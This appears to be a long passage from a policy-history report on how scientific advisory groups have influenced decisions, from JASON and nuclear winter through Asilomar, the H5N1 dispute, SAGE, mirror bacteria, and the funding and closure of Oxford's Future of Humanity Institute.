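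The government does not always use scientists' advice as they intend. In 1966 JASON scientists found that bombing North Vietnam had not measurably reduced its ability to support the war in the South, and they suggested a barrier of sensors and mines instead. McNamara liked the barrier, but the bombing continued, and the air force later used the sensors to find more targets in Laos.

JASON's best-documented effect on nuclear policy came in 1995. Governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and American officials disagreed over whether it should allow small ones. The Pentagon favoured allowing tests with an explosive power of up to 500 tons of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. The Department of Energy, which maintains the warheads, asked JASON what such tests would add.

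The physicist Sidney Drell led a team of 14 that included experienced weapon designers. In an unclassified summary dated 3 August, they wrote that the United States could have high confidence in the nuclear weapons it planned to keep. Tests of up to 500 tons would provide some useful information, but mainly if they continued indefinitely, which would defeat the purpose of a permanent ban. On 11 August, President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty with no exception for small nuclear explosions.

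This sequence is much easier to follow than the one in Moscow. A department commissioned JASON to answer the exact question that officials were disputing, and JASON answered it eight days before the decision. Because the team included designers, opponents could not easily dismiss the answer as the work of disarmament advocates.

Even so, Clinton already wanted a ban. France had backed a complete ban the day before, and the heads of the American weapons laboratories accepted one in return for an expensive programme to maintain warheads without testing. JASON's study probably made a complete ban easier to defend, and may have swayed a debate still open inside the government. Without the study, Clinton might have asked for an exception or decided later.

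The treaty opened for signature in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Clinton's decision therefore changed American policy and the treaty's text, but did not change binding international law.

JASON's dependence on contracts has threatened its existence more than once. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding JASON after the group refused to admit members DARPA had picked, and another Pentagon office took over the funding. In April 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew JASON's contract. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that the decision became public when a congressman asked about it at a hearing.

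The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, rescued JASON with a temporary contract that ran to January 2020, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). Members of Congress from both parties called for a permanent solution, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The NNSA then moved to extend its support for up to a year while the Pentagon tried to restore the old arrangement (ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Renews JASON Contract*). JASON's rescue depended on the NNSA wanting its advice when another client did not. The group survived, and in 2024 the National Science Foundation published a JASON study on the security of American research.

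### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* on what nuclear war would do to the climate. They built on 1982 work by Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who had pointed out that burning cities and forests would fill the air with smoke.

The five scientists estimated how much smoke and dust different nuclear wars would produce, then calculated how much sunlight would still reach the ground. After an exchange of several thousand megatons, light could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs hit cities, because cities contain so much flammable material. If this was right, a country that launched a successful first strike might destroy itself even if no one retaliated.

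Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, without winds, seasons or the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included all three and found much milder cooling, which they compared to autumn. Later research made the danger look serious again. Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in 2007 that a large war could lower the average global temperature by 7 or 8 °C for several years, because sunlight would heat the smoke and make it rise too high for rain to wash it out.

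The main uncertainty is how much soot would get that high. A team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, estimated in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot that high than Robock's group had assumed. The 1983 paper was wrong about how cold the land would get, but it raised a problem that scientists still take seriously.

Sagan publicized the findings in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, nearly two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. This quickly won attention but let critics accuse him of putting politics before science, and the 1986 results gave them further grounds for criticism.

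The theory of nuclear winter influenced American leaders' statements more than their policies. Ronald Reagan mentioned it in a newspaper interview in February 1985 and compared it to the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the 1810s. A month later the Pentagon told Congress that the effect might be real, but argued that this strengthened the case for its existing policies, including Reagan's planned missile defences. In the fullest history of the episode, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), Lawrence Badash found little sign that the theory altered American policy.

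The evidence from Moscow is more favourable but relies on later recollection. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. But he was speaking more than a decade after the events, and he had had other reasons to cut arsenals, including a failing economy and the Chernobyl accident of 1986. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that the Soviet government was using the theory as propaganda, which shows that the government had noticed the research but not that it believed the theory. No published document shows Gorbachev changing a particular proposal because of the research.

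### Access, secrecy and independence

| Case | Access to leaders | Secrecy | Independence | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard and Einstein, 1939 | Direct, through Sachs | Private letter | High | New institution |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Through aides | Secret | Low, as the authors worked on the bomb | Attention |
| Pugwash, 1963 and 1972 | Through participants' contacts | Private talks, public statements | Limited, especially for Soviet delegates | New rule, with a doubtful share of the credit |
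| JASON, 1995 | Commissioned by officials | Classified briefings, public summary | Chooses its members but needs contracts | New policy |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Mostly through the press | Open | High | Attention, possibly more in Moscow |

The link between advice and decisions is clearest for JASON, but JASON was also the easiest group for officials to close. Officials can also dismiss individual advisers. Oppenheimer's career as an adviser ended in 1954, after he had opposed the hydrogen bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Officials could not dismiss Sagan in this way, but they did not have to act on his findings.

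Some of these scientists knew facts that were kept from outsiders, but secrecy prevented them from seeking other allies when officials rejected their advice, as happened to Franck's committee. When scientists helped change a policy from the inside, the leaders already leaned towards the change or had little to lose by it.

The campaign against missile defence in the late 1960s is the best example of scientists changing the policy of a reluctant government. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had advised the government for years, and Garwin was a member of JASON. In March 1968 they explained in *Scientific American* how cheap decoys could defeat the planned system, using only unclassified information. Physicists near Chicago and Seattle told residents that the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 over the system, and the vice-president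 broke the tie in its favour. Three years later Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which ruled out most of the system.

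## What do expert groups on dangerous biology and pandemics show?

The physicists who campaigned against missile defence wanted a government to give something up, but biologists have more often had to ask this of themselves, because some of the danger comes from their own experiments. Their record helps to show whether advice works better or worse when the people it would restrict help to write it, which can't be learned from the nuclear cases.

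### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. He lectured on his work that summer at a school in Sicily, where, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people argued about the hazards over beer until midnight.

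Scientists at a conference in June 1973 decided to make their concerns public. Berg then led a committee for the US National Academy of Sciences, which published a letter in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes one as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that many bacteria carry. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique, signed the letter even though they had more to lose from a pause than almost anyone. No researcher is known to have broken the pause.

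In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. Nearly all were scientists, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. They couldn't measure the danger of the experiments without doing some of them. Philippe Kourilsky, a participant quoted in *Trust in Science*, described the analysis of benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance".

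The participants graded the experiments by estimated risk and matched the precautions to the grade. Sydney Brenner, a biologist at Cambridge, had already recommended such categories to a British government working party. The group agreed on four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Brenner also persuaded them to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all.

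The participants struggled to agree. On the last evening, the lawyers explained that a researcher whose organism hurt someone might face ruinous lawsuits, which focused the participants' attention. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and asked for a show of hands in the morning. According to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, the "consensus" that later accounts mention was a large majority of those present. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, was among the few who objected.

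The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, already had a committee on the subject, and it met the day after the conference ended. Its first full draft of the guidelines was less strict than the Asilomar statement. After other biologists protested, the NIH tightened the text and held a public hearing. It issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976, 16 months after Asilomar. They applied only to laboratories that received NIH money, but a university that broke them could lose its grants.

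This is one of the clearest cases of influence in the history of scientific advice. No official had been planning a pause, so it is hard to see who else would have started one. The NIH could also adopt the advice without asking Congress. It is less certain whether the guidelines reduced any risk. Experiments over the next few years suggested that the danger was much smaller than Berg's committee had feared, and the NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978.

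### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. *A Controversy On Tape* lists questions people were asking at the time, including whether it was ethical to move genes between species at all. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that the scientists turned a political question into a technical one about laboratory safety, which only they were qualified to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. *CRISPR as agent* criticises the language of the Asilomar statement for presenting scientists as the people with the power and the responsibility to restrain the technology.

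The conference also left out the technicians and cleaners who would be the first to fall ill, and the people who lived near the laboratories.

Berg later replied that the participants had only a few days and could barely agree on safety, and that adding weapons and human engineering to the agenda would probably have prevented any agreement. He also thought scientists won the public's trust because they raised the alarm themselves and let journalists watch them argue.

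Some independent evidence supports the scientists' side on laboratory safety. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local citizens, none of them specialists in the field, to review them. After months of hearings, the board reached much the same conclusion as the scientists and accepted the NIH guidelines with modest additions.

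That doesn't answer the complaint about the agenda, because the council had not asked its board about weapons either. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to develop biological weapons using the new genetics. A conference in California could hardly have stopped it, but the participants had left out what proved to be the more dangerous use of their discovery. Their success also made legislation less likely. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills that would have covered industry as well, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

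### A biosecurity board changes its mind

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* gives its composition as 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement, and non-voting members from 15 federal agencies. In June 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing such research. It was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

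That autumn two teams with American funding submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. More than half the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, though some virologists thought the true death rate was lower because doctors were missing mild cases. Officials asked the board whether the journals should publish the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board could only make recommendations because it had no legal authority over publication.

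In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its members thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They did not want to withhold the full papers from people with a legitimate need, such as officials watching for dangerous mutations in birds.

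In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they later extended to a year. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva with 22 participants from 11 countries, mostly flu specialists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The participants called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts. On 30 March the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

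The official reason was that the revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes a board member, Ken Berns, who said more bluntly that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international way to send the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to create one. Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained to officials that they had arranged the March meeting to favour publication.

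All three explanations may be partly right, but Berns's should worry other advisers most. The board had recommended something that was nobody's job to do. American cities dropped most of the new messages they had tested for much the same reason, even though these were only letters and emails.

The controversy led the government to act on the board's 2007 proposal after four years of neglect. On 29 March 2012, the day before the vote, the government told its agencies to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents for possible misuse. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, because a proposal was ready when officials suddenly needed one.

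The funding rules have been unstable ever since:

- **2013:** The health department began to review certain H5N1 experiments before paying for them.
- **October 2014:** After accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.
- **December 2017:** The health department replaced the pause with a special review, though officials sent only a handful of projects to it in the following years.
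- **May 2024:** The White House issued broader rules, which followed many of the board's recommendations from the year before.
- **May 2025:** On the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them, and to suspend funding for dangerous research of this type in the meantime.

In *H5N1*, Susan Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board, lamented the lack of any consensus on oversight. The government made the last four of its changes after she wrote this. The board clearly helped put the subject on the agenda and supplied much of the text. But a rule that lasts only until the next accident or election improves safety less than its wording suggests.

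### SAGE and the first months of COVID-19

Flu researchers had a stake in what the board decided, but members of Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had no comparable stake, since most of the burden of a national lockdown would fall on other people.

The government convenes a new SAGE for each emergency. In 2020 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, co-chaired it. Officials in the Cabinet Office and other departments sent it questions. Subgroups on modelling and behaviour wrote papers, the main group agreed a short consensus statement, and Vallance and Whitty took the advice to ministers. Like the International AI Safety Report, SAGE was supposed to describe the evidence and leave policy choices to politicians.

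That division of labour works badly if politicians haven't decided what they want. In its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry praised the quality and speed of SAGE's work but found that the government's failure to state clear objectives had limited the value of the advice. Scientists can estimate how far each measure would slow an epidemic, but they can't tell ministers which measures are enough until ministers say whether they aim to stop the epidemic or to flatten its peak.

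SAGE first met about the new virus on 22 January. On 5 March it supported plans to start isolating people with symptoms and their households within a week or two, and to protect older people after that. On 13 March its members concluded that Britain had more cases than they had thought. They also agreed unanimously, according to the minutes, that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. On 16 March SAGE advised further social distancing "as soon as possible", and Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people the same day to avoid pubs and unnecessary contact. He ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

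The government therefore took about a week that month to act on scientific advice, and less for some measures. On 18 March, SAGE recommended closing schools and the government announced the closures the same day. Most of the delay came earlier, when the scientists were not yet recommending severe measures and ministers were not pressing them for any. Two parliamentary committees concluded in 2021 that ministers had largely followed scientific advice in those weeks, and that the approach was wrong.

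A week matters a great deal in an epidemic, because infections that double every three days grow about fivefold in that time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry relied on modelling which suggested that a lockdown on 16 March 2020 would have prevented around 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* (2025). This figure is only an estimate. The inquiry also thought that earlier, milder action might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Dunton's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports the inquiry's finding that all four UK governments failed to grasp the scale of the threat in early 2020.

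Groupthink had begun before the virus arrived, and the inquiry's first report concluded that it was, on balance, a "systemic flaw" shared by experts, civil servants and ministers, as Civil Service World (2024) reported. They had prepared mainly for influenza and had given too little thought to preventing a new disease from spreading. The inquiry wanted outsiders to challenge official plans routinely. Its second report recommended recruiting experts openly so that a wider range of people could join SAGE, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025).

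The unanimous statement of 13 March illustrates the problem. A consensus among a few advisers who read the same models looks like strong evidence to a minister, who can't see which members had doubts. Wider recruitment might help, but the inquiry found the same habit of mind among officials and ministers. SAGE's members could also answer only the questions they received, though its chairs were free to suggest better ones.

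In the autumn SAGE's advice was much stronger, but the government took much longer to act on it. On 21 September SAGE listed a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", among the measures the government should consider at once. The day before, Johnson had heard from scientists who opposed lockdowns, and the Treasury was worried about jobs. He chose earlier closing times for pubs and more working from home. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice. The people who stood to lose from a lockdown took no part in SAGE's discussions, but they had many other ways to reach the prime minister.

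### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. Chemists can already make some of the mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, which would be made entirely of such molecules.

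In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems might fail to respond properly to the bacteria, they wrote, and natural predators might not keep them in check. They could not rule out a worst case in which the bacteria spread through many ecosystems and killed a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the technology was at least ten years away, acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain, and invited others to challenge it.

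Some of the 38 had wanted to build mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards a mirror cell but gave it up the year before the warning, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Most of the group said they were sceptical of the danger at first. This makes the warning more credible than one from people who had always opposed the work.

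The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a new non-profit, has coordinated much of the effort since. Its donors include the Sloan Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which also funds GovAI. The Sloan Foundation's grant page, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*, describes "scientist-led dialogues" on the threat. The fund's small staff has brought well-known scientists together, paid for meetings and helped international bodies take up the subject.

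The effort probably made many more people aware of the danger of mirror bacteria. Others had raised it before without much result. Two of the 38, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, already belonged to a group that met about four times a year to discuss where such technology might lead. That group's members recall that they had never specifically considered whether to make mirror bacteria (Evans 2025, in *Decision Points*).

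By late 2026 the response was broad but mostly verbal:

- **Researchers.** Two of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 people signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025.
- **Funders.** Several American funders have said they will not support such work, while Britain's main public funder only added the topic to its guidance on misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In late 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative knew of no major international private funder with a specific policy.
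- **Academies.** The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings in 2026.
- **International bodies.** The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board wrote a brief, which United Nations University presents, calling for rules well before mirror life becomes possible. The WHO published an explainer.
- **Governments.** Britain promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity organisations describe their own work. The European Commission's ethics advisers included the subject in a survey of future issues that October, and classed it as long-term.

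No government is known to have banned the creation of mirror life. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still addressed officials who "might encounter" the idea, so presumably many had not yet encountered it.

Some of these responses are also less independent than they look. The Dialogues Fund requested the National Academies workshop. It also provides the secretariat for an international policy working group, whose members were still preparing recommendations in mid-2026. Two of the four co-chairs listed in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the original warning. Matthew Nicotra, another signatory, co-wrote the RAND guide. The panels on AI overlap in the same way. Nobody has made a strong public case for creating mirror bacteria, which is better evidence that the wider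 profession agrees with the warning.

The research stopped before anyone was close to succeeding, so the immediate danger was small and stopping has reduced risk only a little so far. The warning will have been very valuable if it still restrains people in twenty years, when the work may be much easier. A voluntary norm may not last that long, because scientists who never signed anything will be running the laboratories by then, and some may work for governments or companies that don't publish.

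### When the people who bear the cost give the advice

| Advice | Who would bear the cost | Their part in writing it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Molecular biologists | They wrote it | NIH guidelines in 16 months |
| US board, December 2011 | Flu researchers | Small | The board reversed itself within four months |
| Geneva meeting, February 2012 | Flu researchers | Large | Both journals published in full |
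| SAGE, September 2020 | Businesses, workers and the public | None | Lockdown after 45 days |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | The few researchers who hoped to make them | Large | Researchers stopped; no known ban |

Advice seems to win acceptance faster when the people it would burden help to write it, because they are often the ones who have to comply. Berg's committee could not have enforced a pause, and nobody could have checked every laboratory, so the pause depended on researchers trusting the people who asked for it. Flu researchers likewise kept to their own year-long pause while they opposed the board's recommendation on publishing.

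But following the advice meant giving up much more in some of these cases than in others, and that may explain the results better than who gave it. Advice that required little sacrifice would probably have done better whoever wrote it. The biologists of 1974 gave up some experiments for a matter of months. Mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away, and Adamala and colleagues thought their likely benefits small. By contrast, Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished papers at two of the world's leading journals, and a lockdown costs a country billions of pounds a week.

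Participation does not necessarily make the advice less strict, but it may make it narrower. The Asilomar scientists recommended stricter laboratory safety measures than later evidence justified, and Adamala and colleagues want a complete prohibition on mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards. Yet the Asilomar statement allowed most recombinant DNA work to resume, and the mirror warning recommends no new restrictions on most work with mirror-image molecules. Those limits may be right, but they also suit researchers with careers in the field.

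The Geneva meeting is the clearest example of people with a stake in the outcome weakening advice. Participants with a strong interest in publishing recommended publication, and the government's board did the same six weeks later. Excluding such people did not guarantee strong advice, however. SAGE's members had little to lose from a lockdown, but they were slow to recommend tough measures in early March because they misjudged the epidemic.

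The dispute over mirror biology now extends to research that scientists are already doing. Adamala and colleagues also asked for steps to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and laboratories are getting better at making the parts. In September 2025 Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror-image molecules in China who was not among the 38, opposed a halt to such research in a *Nature* commentary. *Mirror Life* (2025) lists the commentary alongside a news report on the growing dispute about where to set the limits. If the Carnegie working group proposes limits that rule out some of this research, some of the scientists who readily gave up mirror bacteria will have to decide whether to give up experiments they had planned for next year.

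## Who pays for these groups, and whom do they answer to?

The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded FHI, GovAI and the campaign against mirror bacteria. These groups are unelected, and the main bodies that can make one change course are its donors and its host university. Oxford used that power to close FHI.

### Where FHI's money came from

FHI's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history, according to Ough. The gift created what is now the Oxford Martin School, which paid for FHI's first years. Sandberg reports that between 2005 and 2016 about 60 per cent of FHI's funding came from the School, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors.

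| Funder | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grants | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The percentages appear to leave out competitive research grants that FHI's staff won, such as €2 million from the European Research Council and $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Even counting those, Open Philanthropy's two grants were worth about twice as much as all the rest combined.

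FHI had several funders but still could not choose its subjects freely. In the early years its staff took on less relevant projects to pay the bills, including one for the European Union on the ethics of human enhancement. The insurer Amlin wanted to know whether insurers that all rely on the same imperfect models of catastrophe might fail together. Sandberg calls this work useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it to another group. Open Philanthropy's money came with few conditions, and Sandberg writes that it let FHI expand where its staff thought it would make the most difference.

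A foundation that shares a group's aims has little reason to interfere. The drawback is that the group no longer needs to convince anyone who doubts those aims.

### What dependence on one donor can change

Open Philanthropy, a large donor, does not seem to have decided what FHI studied, because FHI turned towards AI around 2011, six years before Open Philanthropy's first grant. The donor probably had more effect on which parts of the field grew. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and $37 million to other projects on global catastrophic risk. AI's share was 59 per cent, though not all of that money concerned existential risk. Young researchers would have found far fewer jobs studying supervolcanoes than AI.

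Short contracts may add to a donor's influence. FHI hired people for two or three years and then kept about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg defends this because it let FHI take a chance on unusual people. But someone whose contract ends next year has a reason not to offend the foundation that pays for many of the other jobs in the field.

A group can also suffer when its donor gets into trouble. In the summer of 2022, FHI's staff were among the many researchers travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give away large sums to protect the long-term future. His company collapsed that autumn, and it emerged that he had defrauded its customers. The scandal damaged the reputations of FHI and his other allies.

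### Why Oxford closed FHI

The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, could not hire people fast enough to use Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million. In 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and a large part of the money remained unspent.

Oxford's procedures hindered at least one project meant to help people outside the university. Early in the pandemic, FHI researchers set up a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to add longer-range global forecasts that could warn of a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the university found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because the team wanted to hire outside software engineers. Governments might not have acted on the warning anyway, since British ministers were slow to follow even SAGE's advice that autumn.

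Sandberg blames FHI's decline on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend one small grant that a funder and the university had already approved. FHI's closing notice, reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, also refers to "increasing administrative headwinds".

Some former staff think FHI caused much of this itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Ough quotes, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He recalls the faculty's head of administration having a terrible reputation at FHI when he arrived in 2011. He began meeting the man monthly and found that the faculty would allow nearly everything FHI wanted if someone followed the right process. Ough also reports smaller irritations, such as staff travelling without risk assessments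 and the faculty having to keep paying for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Nick Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but said it had set FHI back by about a year.

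FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. The attempt failed, and staff told Ough that it was badly received. It is the clearest known case of FHI trying to use its donor's influence against the university.

In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email came out, so the scandal can't have started the quarrel, though it probably made it worse. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

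Oxford has never explained the decision in detail. A spokesperson called it "difficult" and thanked the researchers for an "important contribution", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The university told Ough only that it regularly reviews how it organises research. Bostrom says he was told that Oxford lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

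The faculty's rules can't be the whole explanation, because the Global Priorities Institute, another young Oxford centre with large ambitions, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. Ough describes the institute as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand, so the faculty may have valued its papers more. But Sandberg, FHI's own historian, also concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious mistakes in dealing with other parts of Oxford. FHI's critics agree, so this is probably true.

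Oxford therefore had real power over FHI, but their known disputes were about posts, grants and procedures, not about whether FHI had given governments good advice.

At Cambridge, CSER already had a board of senior professors, most of them from outside the field, when Ó hÉigeartaigh became its first executive director, and he had much less freedom than Bostrom. In 2023 the university made CSER part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside two centres that work on AI.

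### GovAI on its own

GovAI was FHI's largest team when it left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. For a few years it belonged to Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation.

GovAI's donors that year included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, along with many people who gave through online platforms. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and Longview advises wealthy donors. All three organisations have close ties to effective altruism, so GovAI's funders are not very varied even though there are several of them.

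GovAI does not publish how much each donor gave, so outsiders can't tell whether it could manage without its largest donor. If one donor paid half of its $11.9 million in annual costs, losing that donor would leave GovAI almost $6 million a year short. FHI's figures are more informative, but Sandberg published them only when FHI closed.

GovAI also answers to a board of five, at least three of whom used to work at FHI. A fourth, Helen Toner, runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which Open Philanthropy helped found with $55 million. These directors understand the work well enough to notice if it is poor, but they are less likely to ask whether GovAI is working on the wrong problem.

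### Should so few people define the risks?

Jehn and colleagues found that most research on these risks comes from the United States and Britain. Attention is also concentrated on a few ideas. By May 2021, other scholars had cited Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk 1,046 times. A 2018 paper proposing a different approach had 24 citations, though it had been out for much less time.

Cremer and Kemp, who worked at FHI and CSER respectively, took these figures from Google Scholar for *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the best-known writing in the field rests on three beliefs that few people share, which they call the "techno-utopian approach":

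- **Transhumanism:** it would be good for people to use technology to become beings with much longer and richer lives.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, so the world improves when more happy people exist.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some decisions, what matters most is the effect on the very distant future.

Together these can make a tiny reduction in risk look more important than anything else. One low estimate is that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that figure, a project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ expected lives, or ten billion, which is more than everyone now alive. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of extinction, so the result depends almost entirely on guesses.

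Cremer and Kemp also object to the definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, like extinction by nuclear war, though most people would surely disagree.

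Cremer and Kemp think this outlook leads to dangerous advice. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord rates AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century, but recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of halting or delaying it. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered technologies so destructive that only constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps through wearable cameras, could prevent disaster. His argument applied only if such technologies exist, but governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept. Cremer and Kemp's best example is nuclear weapons, which led the United States to let one person order an attack and to keep far more secrets from its citizens.

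As remedies, they propose studying the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of the far future, stating moral and factual assumptions openly, and learning from research on climate and disasters. They also want the field to include people with more varied backgrounds, and they want citizens' assemblies to judge its policy recommendations before governments adopt them.

### How well the criticism holds up

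Few moral views favor human extinction, as Cremer and Kemp accept. People can support a treaty against engineered viruses without being total utilitarians, and most of the policies these groups have had some part in don't depend on assumptions about trillions of future people. Congress's definition of existential risk covers only extinction, so it already leaves out the part of Bostrom's definition that Cremer and Kemp find hardest to justify.

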